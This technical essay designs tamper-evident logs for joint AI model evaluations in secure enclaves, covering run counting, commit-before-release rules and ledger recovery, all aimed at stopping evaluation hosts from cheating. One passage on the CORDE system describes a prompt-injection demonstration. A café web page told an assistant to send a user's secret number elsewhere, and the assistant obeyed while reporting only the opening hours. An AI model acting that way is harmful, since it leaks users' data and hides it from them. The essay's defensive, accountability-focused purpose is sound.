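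In a private log, only the parties and the adjudicator can read entries, while witnesses and the public see checkpoints. Each checkpoint states the number of entries, so without heartbeats, this arrangement hides little about activity. Inclusion proofs can also leak information about other entries. For example, the proof for e2 contains L3, a plain hash of e3. If e3 contains only guessable text, such as "run 2 authorised", anyone who receives the proof can guess the text and check it against the hash. Every entry should therefore contain at least one salted commitment, even when nothing in it seems secret.

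These measures don't fully hide the log's existence, because witnesses need its name and key. But if many companies shared the log and it ran with heartbeats long before a test began, it would still conceal who is testing what and when.

### When the number of runs must stay visible

Hiding the number of runs from everyone would defeat the purpose of the log, because readers could no longer correct for repeated tries. An owner whose model passed only one of ten runs could publish that pass with a valid inclusion proof, and readers could not tell whether the other nine entries were failed runs or heartbeats.

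The two rivals and the adjudicator must therefore always be able to count the runs. The public doesn't need to while a test remains private. Once a company uses a result to reassure customers or a regulator, those customers or that regulator need the count too. The company should then publish the VRF outputs and proofs for every run and for the next unused run number, so that readers can confirm that the log has no entry for that number.

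A company that wants to keep even the number of runs private has one reasonable alternative, which is to base the pass mark on the maximum number of runs its registered plan permits. If the plan permits ten, each run must meet the stricter pass mark that allows for ten tries. A pass is then credible to readers who know only the limit, whichever run it came on. This makes the test harder to pass, and somebody the company doesn't control still has to count the runs to make sure there were no more than ten.

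## Making sure that every run reaches the log

A count of runs is wrong if some of them never reached the log, and neither a Merkle proof nor better record-keeping can rule this out. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of what an AI system decided and did, and warns that a missing record of an action does not prove that nothing happened. To judge whether a set of records is complete, readers need a list of what it should contain. A registered plan provides such a list for the agreed tests, so readers can see which of them never started, but it cannot list extra runs that a host wants to hide. To catch those, the parties have to make logging a condition of running the test.

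Two rules can make sure that every run reaches the log. At the start of a run, the enclave gets the keys to the model and the questions only after it presents a receipt for its start entry. At the end, nothing leaves the enclave until the log has confirmed the entry that describes it, a rule called commit before release.

### Exchanging a receipt for the keys

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues set out, each side uploads its secrets once it has checked the enclave's attestation. The rule for starts adds a second check. Suppose that both sides have encrypted their material and that each keeps its decryption key on its own server:

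1. The enclave boots, generates its boot-time key and obtains an attestation.
2. It submits a start entry that identifies the plan and the run and includes its measurement and boot-time key.
3. The log adds the entry and returns a receipt.
4. The enclave sends the attestation and the receipt to both key servers.
5. Each server checks the attestation. It also checks that the receipt comes from the agreed log, that the entry names this enclave's boot-time key, and that the plan permits another run.
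6. Each server encrypts its decryption key so that only the holder of the boot-time key can read it.
7. The enclave decrypts the model and the questions and begins the test.

The enclave has nothing to test until step 6. A host needs a new start entry for each enclave it launches, because each launch has its own boot-time key and an old receipt refers to an enclave that no longer exists.

A run needs both keys, so either side can enforce the rule against the other. But if the owner and the evaluator collude, both servers could hand out their keys without a receipt. The enclave's software should therefore also refuse to start without a receipt. Removing this check changes the enclave's measurement, so a regulator can reject the result. The software should also allow only one test per start entry, or a host could repeat the test within a single launch.

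The parties could instead give the keys to outsiders. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) analyses a scheme called transparent decryption, in which several trustees each hold a share of a decryption key. Anyone who wants something decrypted must first record the request in a Merkle tree log. Each trustee keeps the last root it saw, and uses its share only if the request is under the new root and the new root extends the old one. The data's owner can also send each trustee a random number to sign together with its current root, and then check that the trustees see the same log.

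Cheval and colleagues use ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove that if somebody else learns the secret, an owner who can read and verify the log will find a decryption request there. The proof assumes that the trustees behave correctly. An owner who cannot read the log should assume that the secret has been decrypted. Likewise, an evaluator who is locked out of an evaluation log should assume that there was another run.

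### What a missing completion entry means

Under these two rules, a start entry without a completion entry means that an enclave obtained the keys but has not released a result. The run either ended early or is still going, so the plan should set a deadline after which everyone treats the run as aborted.

Commit before release also removes most of the host's reason to abort. In the first section's example, the owner saw a bad score and cut the power before the evaluator received its copy. The rule requires the enclave to log the completion, e5, before anyone sees the score. A host that cuts the power before e5 therefore discards a score it hasn't seen. If it cuts the power after e5, the log shows a finished run whose result somebody withheld. A neutral institute can then open the score if the enclave had already sent it an encrypted copy.

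An abort can still depend on the score, because the owner's code runs inside the enclave and could check the model's answers as they appear, then deliberately crash if they are bad. The list of permitted functions that Trask and colleagues use for hidden code may not prevent this, because code can crash without calling a function that sends data. The parties should therefore count a run that ends early as a full try if the enclave had already received the questions.

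This would be unfair to a host whose machine failed while loading the weights. The evaluator's server could protect the host by releasing the key to the questions last, after checking for a second log entry that the enclave writes once the model has loaded. A failure before that entry would not count as a try.

### CORDE, a working system

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that applies commit before release to users' data. CORDE runs an AI assistant inside an enclave so that the company providing it can't read users' prompts. But an assistant that searches the web has to send some data out. CORDE lets data derived from a user's prompts leave the enclave only after a ledger confirms that it has recorded the data's exact contents, its recipient and the stated reason for sending it, in an entry that the user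 can read.

In a demonstration, a user gave the assistant a secret reference number, told it not to send the number to anyone, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address without telling the user. The assistant obeyed and told the user only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the ledger recorded the outgoing request, including the number. Similarly, an evaluation log would not prevent the host from aborting a run, but the host could not hide that the run had started.

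Shiina and colleagues divide the job into requirements for the assistant's enclave and for the ledger. Most of them carry over to an evaluation:

| CORDE's requirement | Counterpart in a joint evaluation |
|---|---|
| Data leaves only after the ledger has confirmed an entry with the same user, contents and recipient | No result leaves before the log confirms the completion entry |
| The ledger confirms an entry only after committing it | A crash cannot erase an entry that the enclave has relied on |
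| A successful read returns every entry committed before the request, unaltered | A regulator sees every start |
| The ledger generates its own key pair, keeps it for life and signs its answers under it | One public key identifies the agreed log |
| The assistant's enclave uses only the ledger with that key, and tells users which key it is | The test enclave cannot write to a different log |
| The ledger releases the key to stored conversations only to approved software tied to the same ledger | The keys to the model and the questions go only to an enclave tied to the agreed log |

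The requirements about the ledger's key are meant to stop a host from recording its failures in one log and its successes in another. Without them, a host could tie the enclave for run 1 to ledger A and the enclave for run 2 to ledger B, then show the regulator only B. Witnesses don't prevent this. Attestation doesn't either, because two ledgers running the same approved software have the same measurement.

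CORDE tells the two apart by their public keys. Each ledger generates a new key pair inside its enclaves, and the private key never leaves them. The provider gives the assistant's enclave one ledger key at startup, and the enclave cannot switch to another. Before sending any data, a user gets the ledger key from the enclave, and later checks the ledger's records against it. A joint evaluation could adopt this by naming the log's key in the plan and having the key servers refuse any enclave tied to a different log.

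The ledger numbers each user's entries consecutively so that missing entries are visible. To read them, a user sends a fresh random number, and the ledger returns a signed statement containing that random number, the user's identity and the number of the latest entry. As in Nimble, the random number rules out an outdated answer. If the latest entry is number 7, the user must receive entries 1 to 7, each signed together with its position, or the read fails.

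The previous section's method of counting runs also requires consecutive numbers. An enclave may lose the last number it used when it restarts, so the log should assign the numbers, as CORDE's ledger does.

### CORDE's results and limits

Shiina and colleagues ran the ledger on three CCF nodes in Microsoft's cloud. They tested the assistant on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The assistant attempted 723 tasks once with CORDE and once without it:

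| Measure | Without CORDE | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds (+0.44%) |
| Tasks completed successfully | 96 | 96 |
| Outside requests per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Average wait per ledger entry | – | 43 milliseconds |

The servers outside the enclave independently observed 13,402 requests, and every one matched an entry in the ledger. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, no request went out. In a separate test, the ledger handled at most about 880 entries a second.

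With a faster model, the same wait would be a larger share of the total than 0.44%, so the 43 milliseconds per entry are more useful for planning an evaluation. At that rate, a run's six entries would add about a quarter of a second, plus the time to collect witnesses' cosignatures.

These are the developers' own tests, and they acknowledge that the tests are no formal security proof. The design also rests on several assumptions that are weaker between rivals:

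- The operator cannot clone the ledger or roll back its running state. The recent hardware attacks make this doubtful if a rival owns the building.
- The provider avoids any cheating that users could detect, because it would lose their trust. A host facing one embarrassing result might accept some suspicion and report a crash.
- Enough ledger nodes survive. If too many crash, CORDE starts a new ledger with a new key, and users can no longer retrieve the old entries.
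- The code guards every way out of the enclave. The researchers built a tool that checks much of the assistant's code for leaks, but they trust some components without checking them, including the program that runs the model.

A provider could also record a disclosure in encrypted form, so the user sees an entry but can't understand it. The parties to an evaluation should agree on the exact format of everything that may leave. They should also agree that a result does not count if the log becomes unreadable.

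### Which confirmation to wait for

Both rules depend on what the log's confirmation means. CCF sends its first reply before an entry has committed, so Shiina and colleagues changed their ledger application to reply only after the commit. To shorten the wait, they had the ledger sign its state after every update. They also found that a lagging node could give a reader an outdated answer. CORDE therefore treats a request for the latest entry number as a write, which must commit before the reader gets an answer.

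Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured this trade-off on a single computer. The system he describes, RuntimeGuard-AI, checks each request to an AI model against a policy and records the decision. If it replied first and saved the record later, a crash in between would leave a decision without evidence, and no cryptography could bring the record back. The system therefore issues a signed receipt that states whether the record is already on disk. With four requests at a time, an Apple M4 Pro gave these results:

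| What happens before the reply | Median wait | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Record handed to the operating system | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Record saved to disk | 16.0 ms | about 242 |

Saving to disk is more than a hundred times slower, partly because the system writes records one at a time to keep them in order. With only one request at a time, the wait fell to about 4 milliseconds. Either delay is short compared with an evaluation that lasts minutes.

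After a crash, the system discards an incomplete final record but will not open the log if an earlier record is damaged or missing. It recovered 100,000 records in just under a second. If a program repeats a request because it never received the reply, the system returns the original receipt instead of adding a second record. An evaluation log needs this feature too, because a duplicate start entry would look like an extra run.

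Beshane does not claim protection against an operator who restores an older copy of the whole disk, signs two histories, or bypasses the recorder. Saving to disk therefore protects against accidents but not against a hostile host. An enclave has stronger options:

| What the enclave waits for | How the entry could still disappear |
|---|---|
| A first reply from one node | That node crashes |
| A write to that node's disk | The host restores an older disk |
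| A commit by most of the ledger's nodes | Most nodes fail, or one party breaks or controls them |
| That commit, plus witnesses' cosignatures | The ledger fails and enough witnesses help to hide the loss |

An enclave should wait for both the commit and the witnesses' cosignatures before it releases a result. It should check the cosignatures itself, because the host relays its messages and could falsely report that the witnesses had signed.

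### Earlier designs

The idea of making an enclave wait for a ledger entry predates CORDE. *Giving State to the Stateless*, a paper by Kaptchuk, Green and Miers presented in 2019, describes an enclave that stores nothing except a secret key. Before each step of a program, the host must post a commitment to the next input on a public ledger. The enclave runs the step only when it receives proof that the commitment was posted.

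The host can still replay an old step, but it learns nothing new. The input is fixed, and the enclave derives its random choices from its key and the ledger entry, so the replay gives the same output. Kaptchuk and colleagues describe an application that is close to the rule for starts, in which an enclave holds the key to a set of files and decrypts a file only after the user has posted the file's name, encrypted for an auditor. They also describe programs that an enclave will start only once, which would suit a plan that permits a single run. As they point out, the enclave cannot force the host to post anything and can only refuse to continue.

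A joint evaluation could make restarts pointless by fixing in its plan the random numbers that the model and the grader use. A second run after a crash should then give the score that the first would have given. Exact repetition requires care, because a model's output can change slightly depending on which other requests the processor handles at the same time, but CORDE's tests suggest that it is feasible. With random sampling turned off and a setting turned on that removes the influence of other requests, the model gave the same final responses in all 723 pairs of tasks.

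Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, in *Fairness in an Unfair World* (2017), address the moment of release. They give the example of a bidder who is the first to learn that she has lost an auction. She claims a network failure and tries again with a slightly higher bid. A theorem from 1986 shows that when most participants may be dishonest, no general protocol can guarantee that either everyone gets the result or nobody does. Choudhuri and colleagues get around it by adding a public bulletin board:

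1. Each party chooses a secret random token.
2. The joint computation gives both parties the result in encrypted form.
3. The parties exchange tokens.
4. Each party's enclave decrypts the result only if it receives proof that the combined token is on the board.

If one party takes the other's token and disconnects, it still has to post the combined token before it can read the result. The other party then finds the token on the board and can read the result too. The proof is valid only for a fixed range of positions on the board, so a cheating party can't wait until the other party has given up. The prototype used Intel SGX enclaves and Bitcoin's test network, and decryption in the enclave took about 0.04 seconds.

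The same method would prevent a model owner from reading a score and then blocking the evaluator from receiving it. But Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* that such designs require every participant to be able to read from and write to the board. The evaluator therefore needs a connection to the log that does not pass through the host.

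### What no log can capture

The two rules cover runs inside the agreed enclave, but the owner can also test the model on its own machines without anyone knowing. Attestation cannot prevent this, because it describes only the enclave that produces it. The rule for starts keeps the secret questions off unlogged machines, so the owner cannot practise on them. The owner can still practise on similar questions, such as AILuminate's public prompts, and submit its best variant. Secret questions remove much of the benefit, because a variant that did well in practice by luck has no advantage on new questions. Registration can help further by limiting the number of official runs for the whole product line.

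The evaluator can rehearse too. It could try thousands of questions on open models and keep those most likely to produce a striking headline. If the plan commits to the questions, the evaluator can't change them later, but readers still don't know how it chose them, so the plan should state that too.

An owner could also submit a safer model under the name of the one it sells. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that people often suspect organisations of running a different program from the one they claim. CORDE's attested software contains the expected hashes of the model's files and checks the files against them before loading. A test enclave could check the weights against the plan's commitment in the same way. Attestation and registration together would then prove that the tested model is the registered one, but not that customers get the same model.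 To prove that too, the owner would have to serve customers from attested enclaves that make the same check. The plan should also fix the standing instructions and safety filters, because changing either can alter the model's answers without changing its weights.

Finally, a log preserves false statements as well as true ones. Attestation helps with entries that the enclave writes itself, such as the start of a run or its score, because readers can check which software produced them, but it can't confirm a host's statement that the power failed. In the format that Abak proposes for evaluation results, a test recorded as not run at least can't become a pass. If every run that ends early after the questions arrive also counts as a full try, the host gains nothing by lying about the cause.

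## One evaluation, one abort and one restart, followed through the log

The components described so far fit together into one protocol. Its parts have been published, but no one runs the combined system, and building it would probably expose problems that can't be seen in a written design.

In this example, a model owner hosts the test enclave and an evaluator supplies secret questions. They and a neutral institute are the members of a confidential ledger built on CCF. Each member runs one of the ledger's three nodes and can veto new code. The institute also runs a small public log, and adds the ledger's latest signed root to it after every ledger entry. Five witnesses cosign the public log: the owner, the evaluator and three outside organisations. All readers require four cosignatures, so the log can continue with one witness absent, and by the quorum condition two dishonest witnesses cannot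 split it.

The owner and the evaluator each keep the decryption key for their own material on their own server. *Confidential Federated Computations* describes an alternative in which the ledger unlocks such keys for approved enclaves. Neither side would then need a server online when a run starts, and the ledger's workload would not grow with the size of the model, because the ledger never handles the encrypted data. But separate servers are safer for two rivals, because under the alternative an attacker who broke one ledger node and had copies of the encrypted files could read both the weights and the questions.

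### The seven entries

Every entry begins with its type, the hash of the plan, an identifier for the run and the hash of the previous entry under that plan. For example, e5 looks like this:

```
type:       run completed
plan:       hash of e0
run:        VRF output for the model, the test set and run 2
previous:   hash of e4
results:    commitments to the verdict, the score and the model's answers
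sealed:     the verdict, the score and all salts, encrypted for the institute
signature:  made with the enclave's boot-time key
```

The link to the previous entry is most useful in e3. When the evaluator signs the authorisation for run 2, it also signs the hash of e2, so it cannot later claim that nobody told it about the abort.

| Entry | Main fields | Signer | What the owner and the evaluator learn |
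|---|---|---|---|
| e0: plan registered | Commitments to the model, test set and code; pass mark; three runs allowed; three hours per run; recipients; keys of the ledger and the witnesses | Owner and evaluator | The terms, but not each other's secrets |
| e1: run 1 started | Attestation with the measurement and boot-time key | Run 1's enclave | Which enclave may ask for the keys |
| e2: run 1 closed without completion | Deadline; time and stage of the last heartbeat | Ledger | Run 1 can no longer release a result |
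| e3: run 2 authorised | Commitment to the stated reason | Owner and evaluator | The reason they agreed on |
| e4: run 2 started | Attestation with the measurement and a new boot-time key | Run 2's enclave | Which enclave has replaced the first |
| e5: run 2 completed | Committed results and a sealed copy | Run 2's enclave | That a result exists, but not what it is |
| e6: result released | Recipients and a hash of each outgoing message | Run 2's enclave | The result itself, once the messages arrive |

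The institute can read the same fields as the two rivals, and can also open the sealed copy if there is a dispute. The public sees none of the fields, only that the public log has a new root for each entry and when the witnesses signed.

During a run, the enclave also writes a heartbeat every minute that reports whether it is loading the model, has finished loading, or has received the questions. The evaluator's server holds back its key until the model has loaded, so a failure during loading does not count as a try.

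Suppose run 1 starts at 09:00 and its heartbeats stop at 09:47, after the questions have arrived. The ledger closes the run at noon, and the run counts as a full try. At 14:00 both sides authorise run 2 and give a power failure as the reason. Run 2 starts at 14:10 and finishes at 16:10, and the enclave releases the result a few seconds later.

The ledger needs a trustworthy clock to close run 1 at its noon deadline. A host may be able to set a node's clock, and Howard and colleagues designed CCF to depend as little as possible on features of particular chips, including trusted time. The witnesses can supply the time instead, because *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires a timestamp in every cosignature. The ledger closes run 1 once three witnesses have signed times later than noon. At most two witnesses are dishonest, so at least one of those times comes from an honest witness. Any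 member can get a fresh timestamp by submitting the latest checkpoint, because a witness checks the log's signature but not who sent the request.

**Authorising run 2.** CCF's procedure for voting on new code is a good model for e3. Members need not be online at the same time. A ballot can check the ledger's current state, so the evaluator could submit one that approves run 2 only if run 1 has closed. When CCF's default constitution accepts new enclave code, it also cancels all other open proposals. An evaluation ledger should do the same when it accepts a new run, because an unused approval could otherwise authorise run 3 without a fresh decision.

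**Completing run 2.** CCF applies all the changes in one transaction together, so the host cannot let the commitments in e5 through while blocking the sealed copy. The copy should be small. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) notes that storing inputs, outputs and state on a ledger burdens the ledger, and a model's answers to thousands of questions could run to many megabytes. If the sealed copy holds only the verdict, the score and the salts, a power cut after e5 could destroy the answers but not the score.

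**Releasing the result.** The enclave writes e6 before it sends the result, so e6 proves that the result was cleared for release but doesn't prove that it was delivered. The library by Shiina and colleagues lets a program send each recorded value at most once, and only to the recipient named in the record. The test enclave could apply the same rule to the owner's and the evaluator's copies of the result.

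### Which entry may follow which

The ledger stores the current state of each plan and accepts only the entries that the state allows:

| Current state | Permitted entry | Who may write it | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Plan registered | Owner and evaluator together | Authorised |
| Authorised | Run started | One approved enclave | Running |
| Running | Run completed | The same enclave | Completed |
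| Running | Run closed without completion | The same enclave after an error, or the ledger after the deadline | Closed |
| Closed, with runs left | Next run authorised | Owner and evaluator together | Authorised |
| Completed | Result released | The same enclave, or the institute if the enclave has stopped | Released |
| Authorised or closed | Plan withdrawn | Owner or evaluator | Ended |

Heartbeats do not change the state. Releasing a result ends the plan, so the owner cannot use the remaining runs to improve on a bad score. The pass mark must still allow for three tries, because the owner's code could deliberately crash a run that was going badly. To limit an unfit model's overall chance of passing by luck to 5%, its chance in each run must be below about 1.7%.

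The ledger checks the state and adds the entry in a single transaction. CCF may execute the code for one request several times, but it applies the resulting changes only once. If two enclaves submit a start entry for run 2 at the same moment, only one succeeds. If a run finishes just as its deadline passes, it is either completed or closed, depending on which entry comes first. An enclave whose run has closed must not release its result.

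The test enclave itself does not have to store the state. A ledger keeps track of the steps, as in the design by Kaptchuk and colleagues, and here the two key servers check the ledger's receipts.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose that everything up to e3 happens as before, but something goes wrong in run 2.

| What goes wrong | Entries after e3 | How run 2 counts |
|---|---|---|
| The host cuts the power before completion | Started, closed | As a full try if the questions had arrived |
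| The host cuts the power after completion but before release | Started, completed, released by the institute | With its real score |
| The evaluator withdraws before releasing its key | Started, closed, withdrawn | Not as a try |
| The evaluator withdraws after releasing its key | Started, completed, released | With its real score |
| The enclave cannot reach the ledger at the start | None | Not as a run |
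| The enclave loses the ledger mid-run until after the deadline | Started, closed | As a full try if the questions had arrived |
| The host starts a second enclave | Started once, then as usual | As one run |

#### The host cuts the power

The host gains nothing from a power cut before e5, because the result is committed before it is released. After e5, the institute can release the result from the sealed copy.

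The host could also wait until e6 and cut the power between the two outgoing messages, as in the first section's example. The log would then list both sides as recipients, although only one message had gone out. The evaluator would ask the institute for the score and check it against the commitment in e5. The owner could not credibly claim that the run crashed before completion, because e5 and e6 were both recorded before the power cut.

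#### The evaluator withdraws

If the evaluator's server refuses to release the key after e4, the heartbeats show that the model loaded but the questions never arrived. They would show the same if the host had blocked the connection to that server. A signed withdrawal shows that the evaluator refused, but an evaluator that wants to blame the host can choose not to sign one.

By design, the evaluator cannot stop the run once the enclave has the questions. Otherwise, an evaluator that wanted a particular result could withdraw when it suspected a different one. The evaluator could still refuse to sign e3 after an abort, which would leave the owner with one failed try and no result. That would be unfair to an owner whose power really did fail. But CCF records the owner's proposal and ballot even if the evaluator never votes, so readers can at least see who held up the second run.

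#### The ledger is unreachable

If the enclave cannot reach the ledger when it boots, it gets no receipt, and neither server releases a key. If the connection fails later, the enclave can finish the test and keep the result in memory until it can reach the ledger again. If too few witnesses respond to form a quorum, the effect is much the same, except that the ledger may already have committed e5 while the enclave waits.

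A host can fake a ledger failure by blocking the enclave's network connection. The other members should therefore check whether they could reach the ledger at that time. If they could, the fault lay between the enclave and the ledger. The host has the most control there, but a faulty cable would leave the same evidence.

#### The operator restores an old ledger

Restarting one node from old files does no harm, because CCF makes it rejoin as a new node with a new identity instead of resuming from those files. But if two of the three nodes fail, someone could start a recovered service from files copied after e1, which contain neither the abort nor the authorisation for run 2.

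The recovered service has a new public key, but e0 names the old one, so both key servers reject the recovered service's receipts. The members must also vote before the service can open. In CCF, the proposal names both the old and the new identity, so a vote for one recovery cannot approve another. The members should vote yes only after comparing the recovered entries with the latest cosigned root. If entries are missing, the members can resubmit them from their own copies before authorising another run.

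The operator might also roll back the public log. Not counting heartbeats, the log was at size 4 when the witnesses last signed it, after e3. The operator could cut it to two roots and add three false ones to reach size 5. An honest witness would refuse to sign the new checkpoint, because no consistency proof can link the false log to the four roots it signed before. The false log can collect cosignatures from at most the two dishonest witnesses, but readers require four.

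#### The host starts a second enclave

The plan is already in the running state, so the ledger rejects a second enclave's start entry. Without a receipt, that enclave cannot get the model or the questions. CCF records the changes that a request makes, so a rejected request may leave no record. The ledger's code should therefore write each rejected start to a private table, which could give a regulator evidence that the host tried to run the plan in a second enclave.

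### What the record proves about a stop

For each run, the entries prove three things, as long as the hardware is sound and the quorum holds:

- The run started, in an enclave with a known measurement.
- The enclave was still working at its last heartbeat. It may have worked for longer if the host blocked later messages.
- A result could have left the enclave only if the log contains a completion entry for that run.

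Run 1 has no completion entry, so nobody outside the enclave saw its score. For a regulator deciding whether the owner picked the better of two results, this matters more than why the run stopped.

The entries do not prove who or what caused the abort. A power failure, a deliberate power cut, a software bug and a blocked connection all produce a start entry, some heartbeats and then no further entries. Shiina and colleagues likewise acknowledge that users may be unable to tell an error caused by tampering from accidental data loss or a crash. Contradictory statements are much easier to trace than missing entries, which carry no signature. *IA-CCF* (2021) describes a ledger in which anyone can compare the records with users' receipts and identify the machines that signed contradictory statements.

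The reason in e3 is therefore only a statement that both sides accepted. They may have other evidence, such as the data centre's power records, but the host may control those too. For software faults, CORDE offers a more useful method. After the leak in its demonstration, an AI agent inside the enclave examined the saved conversation and identified the malicious web page as the cause. The system recorded the agent's report, which left out the user's secret, before sending it to the provider. Similarly, a test enclave could save an encrypted error log during the run, and a later enclave could examine it without revealing the questions. This would not help much after a sudden power cut, because the last moments would probably be missing from the log.

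#### What the host can guess from the running time

A host that cannot read a score may still be able to guess it from how long the test runs. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 dangerous requests, and that a refusal takes 50 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time) while a full answer takes 800. A model that refuses 95% of the requests produces 87,500 tokens, and one that refuses 80% produces 200,000. The worse model could take more than twice as long, so an owner who knew its model's usual speed could cut the power once a run passed the expected time.

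Shiina and colleagues exclude such timing clues from CORDE's guarantees. An evaluation could make every enclave wait until a fixed time before writing e5, and generate meaningless text until then so that the processors stay equally busy. This would waste computing time and might not hide everything. Counting the aborted run as a full try is a stronger protection, because the owner then uses up one of its three runs on a guess.

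### What the log costs

Nobody has measured the whole protocol, but there are published figures for its parts. Beers and Toner report that the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2 ran in under two hours once the model and the questions were in the enclave, so two hours is a reasonable length for a small evaluation.

Writing an entry to CORDE's ledger took 43 milliseconds on average. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) measured a system that records decisions about AI agents' actions, and found a median of 15.6 milliseconds with one program writing to a chain of records and 45.7 milliseconds with four writing to the same chain. Collecting cosignatures takes longer, but it added less than a second to Valsorda's keyserver, so one second per entry is a fair estimate for writing and cosigning together. Valsorda's software also issues at most one checkpoint a second, so e6 may have to wait slightly longer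 if it immediately follows e5.

| What the enclave waits for | Total wait | Share of a two-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Seven entries | 7 seconds | 0.1% |
| 120 heartbeats, pausing for each | 2 minutes | 1.7% |
| Three entries, each held for the next one-minute slot | Up to 3 minutes | Up to 2.5% |

The first figure is slightly too high, because only e4, e5 and e6 delay run 2. The enclave can avoid nearly all of the second wait by writing heartbeats in the background. The third row applies only if the parties hide the timing of a run from the public by giving all entries regular slots, which would add more delay than recording the events.

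These shares would be larger for a very short test. The computers needed only 71 seconds in the 2024 rehearsal, so three one-second entries would add about 4%.

Capacity should not be a problem either. In *No Decision Without a Record*, a single chain accepted about 77 entries a second with 16 programs writing to it. If each run sends one heartbeat a minute, that is enough for about 4,600 simultaneous runs. A heartbeat every minute also means 1,440 cosignature requests a day, the rate Valsorda registered for his keyserver. The ledger needs little hardware. Each of CORDE's three ledger nodes used three virtual processors and 3 GiB of memory, while the machine that ran the model had 40 virtual processors, 320 GiB of memory and an H100.

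An abort delays an evaluation far more than the logging does. In the example, run 1 stopped sending heartbeats at 09:47, but the ledger did not close it until noon, two hours and 13 minutes later. If the plan had closed a run after ten minutes without a heartbeat, both sides could have authorised run 2 before ten o'clock. But under that rule, a network fault of just over ten minutes would end a legitimate run and use up one of the owner's three tries. The parties have to choose the limit before they register the plan, when neither knows whose connection will fail.
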